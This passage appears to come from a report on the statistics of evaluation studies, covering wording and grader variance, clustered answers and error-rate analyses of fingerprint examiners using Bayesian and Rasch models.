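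More cases cannot remove errors that come from using a single wording or grader. If rewording typically shifts average accuracy by 2 points, a study with one wording can never get its standard error below 2 points, however many cases it uses. With four wordings, the limit would be 1 point. In the safety test, Messing found that the choice of grader mattered much more than the wording. Using three wordings and three graders instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Expanding to five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. A small pilot can show which source of variation matters most for medical advice before the researchers pay for the full study.

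### Answers that are not independent

A common mistake is to treat 200 cases run five times each as 1,000 independent answers. In the example above, that would give a standard error of 1.6 points. The correct figure is 3.2 points if the researchers want to generalize to similar cases, and √(0.05 / 1,000), or 0.7 points, if they care only about those 200. The mistake therefore understates the uncertainty for the first purpose and overstates it for the second. Zhou and colleagues found errors of about a factor of two in each direction in their own data.

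Different cases can also be too similar to count separately. Suppose 1,000 questions are really ten variations on each of 100 patient scenarios, and the correlation between scores on questions from the same scenario is 0.5. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) gives a correction for this:

√[1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5] = 2.3

The standard error would rise from 1.6 to 3.7 points. The paper recommends estimating the correlation from a pilot with several questions from each of at least 15 sources. In one of its examples, the pilot took 2,560 calls and the evaluation took 1,600, so such a pilot is worthwhile only if researchers reuse the estimate.

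Forensic studies face the same problem because each examiner judges many prints and many examiners judge each print. Hendricks and Neumann (2019), in *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies*, reanalyzed the FBI's first fingerprint test to account for differences between examiners. They simulated the test a million times with different assumed rates and based their estimates mainly on the simulations that came closest to the real results. The estimated rates were mostly similar to the originals, but the ranges around them were much wider. For false identifications, the range was 0% to 0.48% of the different-finger pairs shown, compared with 0.04% to 0.24% when every answer is assumed to be independent.

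Hendricks and Neumann are right that treating the answers as independent makes estimates look too precise, but their ranges are probably too wide. They estimate that examiners rate between 18% and 40% of latents in same-finger pairs as having no value. Even if individual examiners' rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, the average over 169 examiners would have a standard error of only about 1.2 points, so much of the extra width probably comes from the approximate method.

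Their approach also estimates each examiner's risk by combining that examiner's record with everyone else's, so an examiner who has made no errors does not automatically get a risk of zero. This would be a useful precaution for an AI service with a clean record, although there are far fewer comparable services than examiners. The individual estimates can be odd. One examiner with one false identification got a higher estimated risk (0.42%) than another with two (0.06%). Hendricks and Neumann suggest that the second examiner may have been unlucky, or their model may be too crude because it ignores how difficult each pair was.

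*Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) takes difficulty into account by applying models from educational testing to the same fingerprint data. The simplest is the Rasch model, which gives each examiner a proficiency and each case a difficulty:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − proficiency))

An examiner with a proficiency of 2 has an 88% chance of being right on a case with a difficulty of 0, and a 50% chance on a case with a difficulty of 2. In the triage study, the Rasch model would allow a fair comparison between clinicians who judged different sets of 40 cases. It requires an agreed answer to each case, which many borderline cases lack. For those cases, the researchers could use a cultural consensus model, which the paper also applies to fingerprints. This model estimates the experts' shared answer from their responses, giving more weight to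 experts who agree more often with the others. A patient's later diagnosis may still show that the consensus was wrong.
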